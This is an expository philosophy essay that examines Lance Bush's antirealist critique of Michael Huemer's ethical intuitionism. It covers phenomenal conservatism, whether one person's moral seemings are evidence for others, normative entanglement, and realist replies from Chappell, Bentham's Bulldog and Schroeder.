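# Lance Bush's criticism of Michael Huemer's ethical intuitionism

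## Huemer's case for moral facts known by intuition

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, defends ethical intuitionism, the view that there are irreducible moral facts and that we know some of them by intuition, without inferring them from other beliefs. Lance Bush, who trained in psychology and philosophy, doubts that anyone can make such facts intelligible and denies that the intuitions Huemer relies on are good evidence for them. The two have debated each other, and Bush has written against other realists who use Huemer's theory of knowledge.

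A moral realist thinks the sentence "murder is wrong" states a stance-independent fact, meaning that murder is wrong whatever any person or group values, prefers or believes about it. On this view, if everyone came to approve of murder, they would all be mistaken. A moral antirealist thinks there are no stance-independent moral facts. An antirealist might say that the sentence is false, that it is neither true nor false, or that it is true only because we disapprove of murder.

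Realists disagree about what sort of fact this is. Naturalists think the wrongness of murder is something the sciences could study, such as the suffering murder causes, while non-naturalists think it can't be reduced to anything of that kind. Huemer is a non-naturalist. In his main book on the subject, *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), he also claims that knowing a moral truth gives us a reason to act that does not depend on our desires. On this view, a man who wants to commit murder and would profit from it still has a reason not to. Philosophers call this supposed property irreducible normativity, meaning that no desires, goals or other non-normative facts explain why the reason exists.

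### From seemings to moral knowledge

The core of the argument is in *Moral Knowledge*, the book's fifth chapter. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Things seem to us to be one way or another, and something's seeming true is different from our believing it.
2. If something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it, unless you have grounds for doubt.
3. Some moral claims seem true as soon as we think about them, before any argument.
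4. So we have some justification for believing those claims, even though we cannot prove them from anything else.
5. That justification lasts until a defeater, a reason that cancels or weakens it, turns up.

The evidence for step 1 is that something can seem true to a person who does not believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer than the other. Someone who measures them will stop believing it is longer, but it will still look longer. Huemer thinks memory, introspection and thought alone also produce seemings. For example, it seems obvious on reflection that the shortest path between two points is a straight one, though nobody has inspected every path between every pair of points. Huemer calls a seeming an intuition if it comes from thinking about the question and does not rest on inference.

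David McNaughton, an intuitionist who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that thought has seemings in this sense. On McNaughton's account, to say that a sum seems right is just to say that you are inclined to believe it, and you would take the remark back on learning that the sum was wrong. Huemer offers a good counterexample, the comprehension axiom of early set theory, which says that for every well-formed description there is a set of exactly the things it fits. The axiom leads to a contradiction when applied to the description "is not a member of itself", yet people who know this still find that the axiom seems right. So an intellectual seeming can sometimes persist after the belief is gone. The example doesn't settle whether moral intuitions are usually like this, and McNaughton is willing to drop seemings and treat the inclination to believe as what justifies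 belief.

Step 2 is the principle Huemer calls phenomenal conservatism. He writes in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) that if it seems to a person that p, then, "in the absence of defeaters", the person "thereby has at least some degree of justification for believing that p". That justification can be slight and easy to lose. Suppose a walnut tree just strikes you, out of nowhere, as having been planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer discusses this case, which comes from the philosopher Peter Markie, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. He is willing to say that you would have a little justification for believing it if you had no reason at all for doubt. But any actual person would have plenty of reason for doubt, since people can't tell the date a tree was planted by looking at it.

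For step 3, Huemer offers the examples that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. "Abortion is wrong" does not count, even for those who believe it, because their sense that it is true depends on other beliefs. Huemer uses two well-known cases to argue that not all moral intuitions depend on prior beliefs in this way. In the first, a doctor could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In the second, you could switch a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Most people approve of switching the trolley but not of killing the patient, and most have trouble explaining the difference. Philosophers who hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences admit that killing the patient seems wrong, although their theory requires it. This would be hard to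 explain if intuitions merely repeated our theories.

The defeaters in step 5 come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that what seems true is false. For example, a stick looks bent in water but feels straight when you run your hand along it. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the seeming is a poor guide, whether or not the thing is true. If you learn that red lamps are shining on a red-looking object, you have no evidence that it isn't red, but you can no longer rely on how it looks. The difference matters in ethics because Huemer accepts that no moral conclusion follows from wholly non-moral premises, so only another moral intuition can rebut a moral intuition. Non-moral evidence can still undercut one. A psychologist could do this, without taking any moral view, by showing that the intuition was a product of upbringing.

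### Why trust seemings in the first place?

Huemer first compares moral intuition with the senses. If you seem to see a glass of water on the table, that is enough to justify believing it is there, though you might change your mind if your hand passed through it and a dozen people in the room said they saw no glass. You don't first have to prove that your eyesight is reliable, and you couldn't do so without relying on eyesight, memory, or some other faculty that would need its own proof. If every faculty needed such a proof, nobody would know anything. Anyone who demands one only for moral intuition has to explain why intuition should meet a stricter standard, especially since, Huemer argues, we rely on intuition to recognise that a piece of reasoning is valid.

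A common reply is that we can check what we see but not what we intuit. Huemer thinks we can check intuitions in much the same way, by asking whether other people share them and whether they fit with our other intuitions. This seems right, but if agreement counts in favour of an intuition, then people who lack it or have the opposite one count against it to some degree.

The comparison also has a limit, which Huemer concedes in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008). We know roughly why eyesight works: light from objects affects our eyes. The reason intuition should track moral facts is "more controversial", and Huemer suggests only that it may have to do with our grasp of abstract objects. So the comparison may well show that we can start out trusting our intuitions, but it doesn't give us anything like the independent account of reliability that we have for vision.

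Huemer's second support is the self-defeat argument, which is meant to catch anyone who rejects phenomenal conservatism. Its premises are these.

1. All our beliefs, leaving aside things like wishful thinking that nobody would call justified anyway, rest on how things seem to us.
2. A belief is justified only if whatever it rests on is a source of justification.
3. Therefore, if seemings are not a source of justification, none of our beliefs is justified.
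4. The belief that seemings are not a source of justification is one of our beliefs, so it is not justified either.

Huemer's reason for premise 1 is that a philosopher who rejects the principle does so because it seems false, or because it seems to clash with something else that seems true. To support premise 2, he imagines Henry, who has read excellent arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept them, and later comes to believe in evolution because a tarot reader tells him it is true. Henry has good evidence, but his belief is unjustified because it doesn't rest on that evidence. Huemer concludes that if the rivals of phenomenal conservatism were true, nobody would be justified in believing them, but he doesn't claim that this directly shows phenomenal conservatism to be true.

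An obvious response is to trust some seemings and not others. Laurence BonJour, the critic Huemer mainly addresses, trusts intuition and introspection but requires more than a seeming in the case of the senses. A moral antirealist might trust the senses and logic but not moral seemings. Huemer replies that the distinction must not be arbitrary, and that whatever feature sets the trusted seemings apart must also help explain why we hold the beliefs. For BonJour, the relevant feature of intuitions is that they present their content as necessary. Huemer objects that we believe that 1+2=3 because it seems true, and would believe it even if we had no concept of necessity.

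The second reply is the weaker of the two. Markie has suggested that a seeming may justify a belief only when certain background conditions hold, even though the belief doesn't rest on those conditions. Suppose one such condition is that the faculty in question is reasonably reliable. Then a belief could rest on a seeming, as premise 1 says, but be justified if the faculty is reliable and unjustified if it isn't, and someone could hold this view without refuting themselves. Huemer has replied to Markie, and the question remains contested. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that the strong form of the principle can escape its difficulties over defeat only by admitting justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances, which means giving up the strong form. The self-defeat argument is therefore a serious problem for someone who distrusts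 all seemings, but much less of a problem for someone who distrusts only moral ones. Against the latter, Huemer has to rely mostly on the challenge to say what is wrong with moral seemings in particular.

### Eliminating the alternatives

Even if all this succeeds and we are justified in believing that murder is wrong, we still don't know what kind of fact that is, if it is a fact. Many antirealists also agree that murder is wrong. Huemer needs another argument to establish that there are irreducible, stance-independent moral facts, and he gives one in the earlier chapters of the book by eliminating the alternatives. He thinks there are five possible positions in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

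| Position | What it makes of "murder is wrong" |
|---|---|
| Non-cognitivism | Neither true nor false; the sentence does not assert anything |
| Nihilism, or error theory | It asserts something, but nothing is really wrong, so it is false |
| Subjectivism | True, because some person or group takes a certain attitude to murder |
| Naturalism | Objectively true, and reducible to descriptive facts |
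| Intuitionism | Objectively true, and not reducible to anything else |

Huemer rejects non-cognitivism because moral sentences work like assertions in every known respect, a point he repeats in a later book that Econlib quotes. He rejects naturalism because no moral belief follows from non-moral premises and observation alone does not reveal that anything is wrong. Against subjectivism, he has argued since an early essay, which Econlib (2006) also quotes, that Nazism would not be right even if we all liked it. He adds that if I have a reason for approving of something, that reason, rather than my approval, explains why the thing is good. The blog post *Ethical Intuitionism Part 1*, which reports the argument about reasons, argues that intuitionism avoids such objections partly because it tells us so little about what moral facts are.

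Huemer's longest answer in *Moral Knowledge* is to nihilism. One nihilist argument is that good and bad, if they existed, would have to motivate any rational being who recognised them, but nothing can do that, so nothing is good or bad. It follows that a nuclear war would not be bad. Huemer instead starts from the claim that a nuclear war would be bad and concludes that one of the nihilist's premises is false. Each side denies the other's starting point, so neither can fairly accuse the other of begging the question. Huemer says we should side with whichever premises are more plausible. The question is then whether it is more obvious that nothing can be intrinsically motivating or that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain.

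This argument is hard to resist as a case against nihilism, but it does not work against subjectivists or naturalists, who agree that nuclear war would be bad and disagree only about what its badness consists in. Arguing by elimination also requires a complete list of the alternatives. McNaughton points out that Huemer leaves out Kantian constructivism, on which moral truths come from the standpoint of rational agents. McNaughton guesses that Huemer would classify it as a form of subjectivism, and suspects that Kantians would dislike being grouped there.

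### Which intuitions Huemer trusts

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer argues that intuitionism need not defend whatever people already think. He begins by presenting the sceptic's case as strongly as he can. The sceptic argues that our moral intuitions conflict with one another and vary with culture, since societies have accepted slavery, infanticide and human sacrifice. Many intuitions, such as the sense that we owe far more to our own children than to strangers, are what natural selection would have given us whether or not they were true. Self-interest and emotion also distort them.

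Huemer's reply starts with a detective who questions six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Four give different number plates and two give the same one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be fairly sure of the plate that two agree on, because the odds of their matching by chance are about one in 145 million. Similarly, a large group of intuitions that fit together could be roughly right even if most intuitions were wrong. The example depends on the witnesses not having colluded, and a shared upbringing or evolutionary history seems much like collusion. Huemer's rules for screening intuitions partly address this problem. He tells us to look for a large body of intuitions that cohere, and to distrust any that are peculiar to one culture or flatter it, would have helped our ancestors reproduce, or favour ourselves.

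Intuitions about particular cases and about mid-level rules such as "adultery is wrong" do badly by these standards. Intuitions about very general principles are less exposed to emotion and custom, but we tend to accept such principles after thinking only of typical examples. Huemer most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, which constrain a moral theory without implying that anything is good or bad. One example is that "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B, A must also be better than anything worse than B. Another is that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is also wrong.

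Huemer uses an example to show how that second principle can challenge a common moral view. Most people think it is wrong to harm one person merely to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. He imagines one act that costs Ann 1 unit of well-being and gives Bob 2, and another that costs Bob 1 and gives Ann 2. On the common view, each act may be wrong. But if both are done, Ann and Bob each end up 1 unit better off, and it is difficult to see what could be wrong with that. Huemer does not claim that this settles the matter, since a defender of the common view has several possible replies. But he thinks a formal principle could ultimately overturn a widely shared conviction, and he already thinks that most conventional sexual morality should be abandoned.

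Huemer says that formal intuitions are not enough to produce a substantive moral system. A nihilist can even accept that "better than" is transitive, because the principle doesn't imply that anything is better than anything else. So the intuitions Huemer thinks most reliable don't show that murder or anything else is wrong, which is awkward for the case against antirealism. To show that, he needs substantive intuitions that survive the screening. He is confident that some do, and finds it hard to believe that bias could leave us not knowing whether the serial killer Ted Bundy's murders were wrong.

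Huemer does not seem to have changed his essential views. The notes to *Metaethics & Moral Realism w/ Michael Huemer* (2022), a podcast interview, list the same five positions and define intuitionism as the view that objective moral properties are irreducible and that we know at least some moral truths intuitively. The podcaster Miles Donahue has since hosted a debate, *Is Morality Real?*, in which Huemer defends mind-independent moral facts against the philosopher Matt Lutz. They spend about 15 minutes on whether intuition can ground moral knowledge before turning to how we know logic and mathematics. The philosopher Philip Goff, who agrees with Huemer that morality is objective, introduces their conversation *Is Morality Objective?* by complaining that most objectivists, including Huemer, still have not faced up to explaining how we know about objective morality.

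## Whether an intuition is evidence for someone who does not share it

Bush's main objection is that even if a seeming gives some justification to the person who has it, it gives little to anyone else. He made this point in a 2025 comment on *Morality is objective*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who borrows Huemer's theory of knowledge. Another commenter, Gustav Alexandrie, had written that undeserved pain seems bad regardless of other people's attitudes to it, and that this is some evidence that it is. Alexandrie was appealing to Huemer's principle, phenomenal conservatism. Bush replied that he doesn't endorse the principle, and that even if he did, it would at best give each person a private, extra source of justification, with "little dialectical force in an argument".

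The wording of Huemer's principle, phenomenal conservatism, supports Bush here. The principle gives justification only to the person to whom something seems true. If it seems to Huemer that torturing infants would be wrong whatever anyone thought, he may have a reason to believe it. But a reader to whom it still doesn't seem true after thinking it over can't use the principle to justify the same belief.

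Bush is not sure there are any seemings of the sort philosophers talk about, but if he had to report one, it would be the opposite of the realist's. In the same thread, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote that some goals, such as promoting happiness, are intrinsically more rationally warranted than others. Bush replied that this makes no sense, and that few things are more obvious to him. He thinks goals are just facts about agents, and that calling one goal more warranted than another is like calling one person's birthday more warranted than another's.

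Lacking a seeming is different from having the contrary one. Someone to whom realism seems neither true nor false has no grounds from seemings for either view. But if realism seems false to Bush, then by Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, Bush has some justification for rejecting it. So the principle, if true, would justify Huemer in being a realist and Bush in being an antirealist, at least until one of them acquires a defeater. Huemer can accept this, since two people can be justified in believing contradictory things if they have different grounds. But he can't use the principle to show that Bush ought to change his mind.

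In *Against the Phenomenal View of Evidence*, Elizabeth Jackson argues against a close relative of the principle, the view that seemings are themselves evidence. She worries that, on this view, people who disagree would hardly ever share their evidence. Two philosophers could read every paper and hear every argument on moral realism and still have different evidence because the arguments struck them differently. This is close to what Bush means by "private".

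Bush also sees no good way to settle a conflict between seemings. Two people who disagree about whether a distant shape is a cow can walk over and look, but Huemer's two checks on an intuition don't settle the dispute between Bush and the realist. They disagree about whether other people share the realist's intuition, and fit with other intuitions doesn't favour either side. Bush rejects stance-independent norms for belief as well as for action, so a realist will struggle to find an inconsistency in his view.

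Bush says in the thread that he has discussed moral realism with Huemer. Huemer does not seem to have answered him in writing, so the replies to Bush have to come from Huemer's published responses to other opponents and from other realists.

### How much is someone else's seeming worth?

Even if Huemer's intuition doesn't directly justify Bush in believing anything, Bush can know that Huemer has it, and that fact might still be some evidence, as a stranger's report about the weather is. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely people would be to have the intuition if realism were true than if it were false.

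An invented example makes this easier to see; neither Bush nor Huemer has proposed these figures. A listener is 50% confident in moral realism. Suppose that a person would report a realist seeming with probability 0.6 if realism were true and 0.5 if it were false. After one such report, the listener's confidence should be

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55.

So the report moves the listener from 50% to about 55%. On the same figures, someone who says they have no such seeming moves the listener from 50% to about 44%, and hearing one person of each kind leaves the listener at 49%. But ten people who all report the seeming, and who came by it independently, would take the listener from 50% to about 86%. In a large and independent sample, the reports would favour realism if more than roughly 55% of people had the seeming.

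Both sides would dispute the numbers. A realist would say that 0.5 is much too high, because if there were no moral facts we shouldn't expect so many thoughtful people to find it obvious that there are. With 0.9 and 0.3 instead, a single report raises the listener's confidence in realism to 75%. Bush would probably say that the two figures should be about equal, since training and social pressure could produce the reports whether or not realism was true. If they are equal, the listener's confidence shouldn't change at all. Bush is also more than 99% confident in antirealism, and on the original figures one report would raise a 1% confidence in realism to only 1.2%. He might reject the whole exercise too, because he argues that every version of moral realism is trivial, false or unintelligible, and nobody can say how often people would report an unintelligible claim if it were true.

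The realist will find it hard to defend any gap between the two figures. Another commenter, who leans towards realism, points out that a claim's truth can't explain why it seems true to some people unless we can also explain why it seems false to others. Huemer concedes that the reason intuition should track moral facts is controversial. Without an account of how moral facts affect what people intuit, it is hard to see why we should expect more realist intuitions in a world with moral facts than in one without them.

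Bentham's Bulldog's account is that evolution made us very clever, and we then worked out moral truths as we did mathematical ones. (The blogger also believes in God, who would want us to know right from wrong, but doesn't expect this to move atheists.) The blogger argues that if evolution had simply given us whatever morality helped us breed, it would be surprising that we hold moral beliefs with no obvious survival value, such as that people on the other side of the world matter as much as people nearby, or that "better than" is transitive. Transitivity is weak evidence, because even a nihilist can accept it. Concern for distant strangers is stronger evidence, but ordinary sympathy combined with a habit of treating like cases alike might produce it without any moral facts. The account justifies some gap between the figures, but probably not a large one.

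### Intuitions that can't lose

In Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics (with Lance Bush)* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bush discusses how philosophers use intuitions in argument. He grants that the realist's opening position looks modest. The realist has an intuition, admits it could be mistaken, and asks the antirealist to show that it is. When the antirealist offers an argument worth, say, two points against realism, the realist replies that the intuition is very strong and worth three. When the antirealist offers an argument worth five, the realist raises the intuition's value to eight. Bush says he has seen realists claim that *any* argument against moral realism is less plausible than moral realism, which lets the intuition decide the matter regardless of the opposing arguments.

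It can be reasonable to reject an argument because its conclusion is harder to believe than its premises, as we do with purported proofs that motion is impossible. But the realist Bush describes goes wrong by deciding how much weight the intuition has after seeing the argument. Appealing to the intuition's strength is also a bad answer to an undercutting defeater. Someone who has just learned that an object is lit by red lamps can't defend the belief that it is red by saying that it looks extremely red.

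Bentham's Bulldog comes close to making this reply to the evolutionary argument against moral intuitions. The blogger says that a debunking story can be consistent but less plausible than the belief it debunks, and compares it to a theory on which a brain worm created the world and misleads us about it. This works against the brain worm theory because we have no reason to believe it. But we have independent reasons to think that natural selection shaped our moral feelings, as Bentham's Bulldog partly admits. We can't determine whether it distorted our sense of what is plausible in ethics just by consulting that sense. The separate claim that our cleverness corrected the distortion is a better answer.

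Bush also has to explain why so many philosophers are realists if the case for realism is so poor. He raises this problem himself in the interview, where he calls it a tough question and says that realists outnumber antirealists among academic philosophers by more than two to one. He answers that a majority is weak evidence if its members all rely on the same faulty method. Most people who write horoscopes believe in astrology, but nobody takes this as good evidence for astrology. Bush assumes here that the realists' method is faulty, which a defender of intuition would deny. But he is right that agreement is better evidence when people reach their views independently, and Huemer's example of the getaway car depends on the same condition.

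Bush's other explanation is social pressure. As a graduate student in philosophy, he held the minority view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, and he remembers people reacting with disbelief or near hostility and repeatedly asking whether he didn't have the intuition. He has met the same reaction over moral realism. Many antirealists say that they have the realist intuition and reject it on reflection, but Bush says he doesn't even have it, and he suspects that some people who lack it talk themselves into having it or simply say that they do. We can't judge from one person's recollection how often this happens. Bush's own intuitions could also have been influenced, since he admits that years of studying the subject may have given him an abnormal way of looking at morality.

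A related objection to phenomenal conservatism doesn't depend on anybody's sincerity. Hanna (2011) argues in *Against Phenomenal Conservatism* that if the principle were true, a belief could justify believing its own content in cases where it plainly shouldn't. Suppose a student accepts moral realism because a teacher does, and after some years it seems true to the student. It would be strange if the student now had a justification that was missing at the start.

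### The realists' replies

A realist might first reply with the self-defeat argument, which says that anyone who rejects seemings must do so because of how things seem. Bentham's Bulldog uses it in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a post aimed at users of the forum LessWrong, who mostly reject moral realism. The argument doesn't answer the objection about private justification, even if it works against people who distrust all seemings. Bush can grant for the sake of argument that seemings provide justification, and deny only that Huemer's seemings provide it for Bush.

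Chappell gives a more relevant reply in the forum thread. Every argument has premises that a determined opponent could reject, so the realist's argument isn't faulty just because Bush rejects some of its premises. Chappell compares arguments to invitations. You can decline an argument if you don't find its premises plausible, but that doesn't make it a bad argument, just as a party isn't bad because you didn't want to go. And when two people disagree about their most basic premises and neither can persuade the other, one of them may still be mistaken.

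This seems right, and it limits what Bush's objection can show. A seeming's failure to persuade outsiders doesn't imply that the realist should give it up, or that realism is false. But Chappell's defence only lets realists invite people who already share their premises, and many realists want to do more than that. Bentham's Bulldog, for instance, calls antirealism "crazy" and its consequences "completely nuts". Bush replies to Chappell that realists often claim to speak for common sense and then ask antirealists to carry the burden of proof, which realists can't do if they are only issuing invitations.

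*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* also offers a way for one person's seemings to count as evidence for others. For readers who doubt Huemer's principle, Bentham's Bulldog proposes a narrower one, "Wise Phenomenal Conservatism", on which something's seeming true to competent observers after careful reflection gives *us* some reason to believe it. Bentham's Bulldog made the change to deal with crazy seemings, like the one about the walnut tree. It also helps against Bush, since "us" includes people who don't have the seeming themselves.

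The principle runs into difficulty when competent observers disagree. Bush trained in philosophy and psychology and has spent years on the question. If his contrary seeming counts as evidence, the principle gives us a reason to believe antirealism too. Anyone who discounts it needs a reason, other than his rejection of realism, to think he isn't a competent observer.

Bentham's Bulldog addresses disagreement while answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that a belief needs confirmation when people disagree about it and there is no independent reason to prefer one side. The post gives several replies of uneven quality.

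- Few people disagree. In a small poll on Twitter, 82.6% agreed that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if nobody thought so. But people who answer a Twitter poll are not a random sample, and it is a further question what they took themselves to be agreeing to.
- We don't abandon our political beliefs because other people reject them. This is true, but perhaps we should hold many of them less firmly, and Sinnott-Armstrong asks only for confirmation.
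- Antirealists tend to hold other implausible views and to give moral intuitions too little weight. The second half of this is no independent reason at all, since the weight of moral intuitions is what the two sides disagree about.
- Many antirealists don't understand what it means to call something wrong, whereas realists do, and we would discount critics of quantum mechanics who didn't understand the theory.

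If critics who don't share the realist's intuition failed to understand what realists mean, that would be a good reason to discount their disagreement. We can test whether a critic understands quantum mechanics by asking for a calculation, but in the moral case Bentham's Bulldog's evidence is that realists grasp the meaning directly, which is another private seeming. Bush thinks there may be nothing to understand.

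Huemer's published answer to moral disagreement is more careful. He says we can rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, even if many other intuitions are wrong. But this probably doesn't help with the dispute between Huemer and Bush. The detective could trust the two witnesses who agreed because a number plate has millions of possible values, so they were unlikely to match by chance. Whether there are stance-independent moral facts is a yes-or-no question, so two witnesses who were guessing would agree half the time, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence.

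Huemer's rule of distrusting intuitions that would have helped our ancestors reproduce might count against the intuition that morality is objective. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg suggests that moral feelings are useful because they make us want the whole tribe to behave well, and that this is why they seem to come from something beyond our own psychology. Greenberg presents this only as a suspicion, and Bush doesn't adopt it, because he has no sense that morality is objective and doubts that most people do.

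### Can someone distrust moral seemings and nothing else?

An antirealist could go further than Bush's objection requires and give moral seemings no weight at all, even for the people who have them. Huemer warns that this scepticism will spread to everything else. Fullmer (2023), in *Moral Realists and the Problem of Moral Knowledge*, argues against Huemer that moral intuitions are only a subset of intellectual seemings, and that we can reject them without global scepticism. This is logically possible, because rejecting some seemings doesn't commit anyone to rejecting all of them, but the antirealist still needs a reason to reject moral intuitions and not other seemings.

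Some of the forum commenters suggest that beliefs about physical objects can be tested in ways that moral seemings can't. A person who denies that there is a table in the room will soon walk into it. One person can hide an object in a box, and another can open the box later and see whether their reports of what is inside match. Someone who believes that murder is permissible may end up in prison, but this is because other people disagree, and it would happen whether or not those people were right.

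Bentham's Bulldog replies that logic and mathematics rest on intuition too. People often judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, and the blogger asks how we could know they are wrong without an intuition about probability. One answer is that we can count. However often you deal from a pack of cards, you will never be dealt more red kings than kings. Counting relies on some logic, so this answer doesn't remove intuition entirely, but we have reason to trust that logic because it helps us predict what we will be dealt. Other intuitions on the blogger's list, such as that nothing can have a colour without a shape, are harder to test. A consistent antirealist might have to be less sure of those, which is a drawback, but a much smaller one than having to doubt that there are tables.

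Chappell's harder case uses the word "grue", which describes anything that is either green and discovered by 2030 or blue and discovered later. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue. It is reasonable to expect emeralds found after 2030 to be green and unreasonable to expect them to be grue, and Chappell thinks this would be so even if they turned out to be blue. So turning out to be right can't be what makes an expectation reasonable. If we accept facts about what it is reasonable to expect because they seem true, and they are no less mysterious than moral facts, it looks arbitrary not to accept moral facts for the same reason.

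Bush avoids the charge of arbitrariness by rejecting stance-independent norms of every kind, including norms about what to believe. He still says that some ways of getting true beliefs are better than others, and that people who ignore the truth will suffer for it. He can also go on believing in tables and emeralds and predicting what they will do. But he can't say that someone who expects grue emeralds is being unreasonable by a standard that holds whatever anyone's aims are. Many people will find that hard to accept, and Chappell's case gives them a reason to take moral seemings more seriously, but Bush doesn't share the seeming it relies on either.

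Another worry is that we couldn't argue about ethics at all without some trust in our moral intuitions. Even a utilitarian who distrusts most of them seems to need the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Bush reasonably answers that we can argue from what people care about. He opposes torture and wants other people to oppose it, and in the Clearer Thinking interview he says there are facts about which institutions would best serve people who want different things. On this approach, preferring one death to five is a value most of us hold, and it doesn't have to be evidence of anything.

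Bush's own view leaves him with conflicts he can't settle. If two people have fully thought through what they value and one of them still favours torture, Bush is no more likely than Huemer to persuade this person. Unlike Huemer, he doesn't claim that this person has overlooked a fact, so he doesn't have to explain how the rest of us noticed it.

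## What the intuition is supposed to show

Even if Huemer's intuitions are good evidence, we need to know what they are evidence of. Bush thinks realists often report an intuition that an antirealist could share and then count it in favour of realism. His example is Gustav Alexandrie's remark about undeserved pain. Bush agrees that such pain is bad regardless of other people's attitudes. He thinks it is bad because he disapproves of it, and other people's approval wouldn't change that. Similarly, he thinks pineapple on pizza tastes good whatever other people think of it, and this doesn't make him a realist about taste.

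Bush says the intuition suggests realism only if the pain seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it, including the person making the judgement and the person in pain. So an antirealist can consistently say that torture is wrong whatever other people think. Adding "and whatever I think" is meant to rule out antirealism.

The second sentence is still ambiguous. An antirealist who hates torture can say that it would be wrong even if a drug made everyone, including her, approve of it, because she is judging that imagined world by the values she has now. So she can agree with the claim Bentham's Bulldog sets out to defend in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, that torturing infants for fun is wrong "even if everyone disagreed", and with Huemer, who says much the same about Nazism. She still disagrees with realists about what *makes* torture wrong. Realists think that no attitude does, whether it is one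 we have today or one we would have after taking the drug.

Bush mentions the person in pain, but a realist can accept that pain would not be bad if the sufferer didn't mind it. The realist has to deny that pain is bad because somebody judges it to be bad. Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Morality is objective* that a baby's reaction may be part of what makes it wrong to hit the baby with a hammer. Who won a school debate depends on what the judges thought, but it is still an objective fact that a particular person won.

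Huemer's examples, such as that enjoyment is better than suffering, don't mention attitudes. He writes in *Ethical Intuitionism* that the more obvious something seems, the more initial justification we have for it, and that some moral judgements are "about as plausible as anything is". This is believable for "murder is wrong". But "murder is wrong, and no attitude makes it wrong" adds a second claim, which could be false even if the first is true. So the two together can't be more certain than the first alone, and they may be much less certain.

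How much the intuition has to show depends partly on how we define realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), in its 2026 revision, describes realists as agreeing only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. On some accounts, realism also requires the facts to be independent of human thought. Someone who trusts the intuition that torture is wrong is already close to realism in the first sense. But Huemer defends a much stronger view, that moral facts are irreducible as well as stance-independent.

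### Normative entanglement

Bush uses the term "normative entanglement" for combining the moral claim with the metaethical claim. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he gives the example of a realist who asks, "Do you think torturing babies for fun is wrong?" If the antirealist says yes, the realist takes this as an admission that there are objective moral facts. If the antirealist says no, he sounds as though he doesn't mind people torturing babies. Bush compares this to a badly written survey item that asks two questions but allows only one answer. The antirealist should answer the two questions separately, by saying that he opposes torturing babies and would try to stop it, but that he doesn't think there is a stance-independent fact that it is wrong.

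The question is fair to ask an error theorist, who does hold that "torturing babies is wrong" is false. Huemer aims his argument from the badness of nuclear war at error theorists, so it isn't a case of entanglement. It would be one if somebody used it against Bush.

Bentham's Bulldog is harder to defend. *Morality is objective* states the metaethical claim openly, and the blogger says that the wrongness of slavery and baby torture doesn't seem to depend on what anyone thinks. But when the blogger compares moral intuition to seeing a table, what appears true is only that "it's wrong to torture babies", and Bush could report the same appearance. The blogger might answer that Bush means something weaker by those words, and does compare some antirealists to religious liberals who say that God exists but mean that there is love in the world. Whether Bush or the realist uses "wrong" in its ordinary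 sense is a question about how people talk.

A realist can also accept Bush's distinction and insist on having the stronger intuition. One blogger does this in *Why I don't believe in subjectivism* (2025), writing that to call a particular real murder wrong is to recognise its stance-independent wrongness. But the blogger then explains that wrongness as a failure to further a goal, such as human flourishing, or as resting on false beliefs, and denies irreducible normative properties. Bush can agree that murder fails to promote flourishing, whatever anyone thinks about it. So someone can sincerely report that something is wrong independently of all our attitudes without reporting the irreducible wrongness that Huemer's view requires.

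### Does wrongness seem irreducible?

Huemer argues that value properties can't be reduced to natural properties because the two are radically different, and if two things are radically different, one can't be reduced to the other. He compares reducing value to saying that Neptune is Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. We can tell that this is false just from our concepts of planets and symphonies, and he thinks we can see in the same way that wrongness is nothing like weighing five pounds.

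In his review of the book, *Huemer's Clarkeanism* (2009), the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who believes that moral facts are real and reducible, objects that "radically different" can mean two things. It may mean only that the properties are very unlike each other. Three-dimensional shapes are very unlike two-dimensional ones, but we may still be able to reduce them to two-dimensional shapes with some help from logic and set theory. Or it may mean "different in a way that rules out reduction", in which case the first premise assumes what Huemer wants to prove. Schroeder is willing to grant that Huemer is justified in his view because it seems true to him. But he says that telling opponents their view seems false doesn't identify a problem with it.

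Schroeder also doubts that a serious proposal for reducing moral facts would seem false, unlike the claim that wrongness is the property of weighing five pounds, which nobody has proposed. A good theory can also give us reason to reject how things seem. Water seems continuous, as if every drop could be split into smaller drops of water forever, but we accept that it is H2O because that theory explains so much. Schroeder thinks a reduction of moral facts might be justified in the same way, for instance by explaining why two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. This seems right, but it only shows that a reduction could overcome Huemer's intuition, and Schroeder doesn't defend a particular reduction in the review.

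### Trivial, false or unintelligible

Bush argues that every version of moral realism is trivial, false or unintelligible. He aims the charge of triviality mainly at naturalists. A naturalist might tell him that moral facts are facts about what increases wellbeing. Bush already believed that some things increase wellbeing, and he can't see what difference it makes to call those facts moral. He says that if you define "God" as a particular chair, you can prove that God exists, but you haven't discovered anything. He rejects some other naturalist theories because he thinks they get the empirical facts wrong.

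Bush admits that a trivial theory may be true. Another commenter asked whether Bush could then be more than 99% confident in antirealism. This is a good question, because a true naturalist theory would mean that there are stance-independent moral facts. Bush's confidence makes more sense if it concerns irreducible normativity, which he says he mainly wants to reject. The charge of triviality doesn't affect Huemer's view, because he rejects naturalism too.

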